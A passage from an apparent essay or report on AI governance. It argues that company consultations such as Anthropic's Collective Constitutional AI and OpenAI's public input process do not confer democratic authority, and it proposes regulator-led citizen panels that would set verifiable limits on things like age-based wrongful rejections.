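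### Opinion and authority

Some people at the companies accept much of the critics' premise that developers lack the authority to choose for everyone. In a policy memo on its experiment, Anthropic acknowledged that a small number of developers primarily set the values of AI models, with little public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the same project, described a growing consensus that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how models behave. OpenAI wanted its consultation to make its decisions more legitimate, but warned that a heavily automated process might not make them legitimate enough.

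A consultation can improve a company's decision without giving the company authority over people who never took part. The company chooses the questions and the participants, and unlike the agencies that Bamberger described, it can ignore the answers without explaining why.

Polls don't authorise governments either. The 83% who want public authorities to shape AI have not approved any particular limit on risk, and majority support in a survey could not justify violating a minority's rights. The critics' premise about democratic authority would still hold if a poll found that most people preferred to trust companies, although that result might lead a legislature to delegate more.

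A public body could make better use of consultation. For example, a regulator could convene a random sample of adults, including some rejected job applicants. They could hear from employers and engineers, then recommend the largest acceptable gap between age groups. The regulator could then set the limit and explain any departure from the recommendation. This might work better than asking the public to write a model's principles. Anthropic reported that the experiment's team was unsure it could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether such training had followed the public's wishes, whereas an inspector with the right data could check a limit on wrongful rejections.
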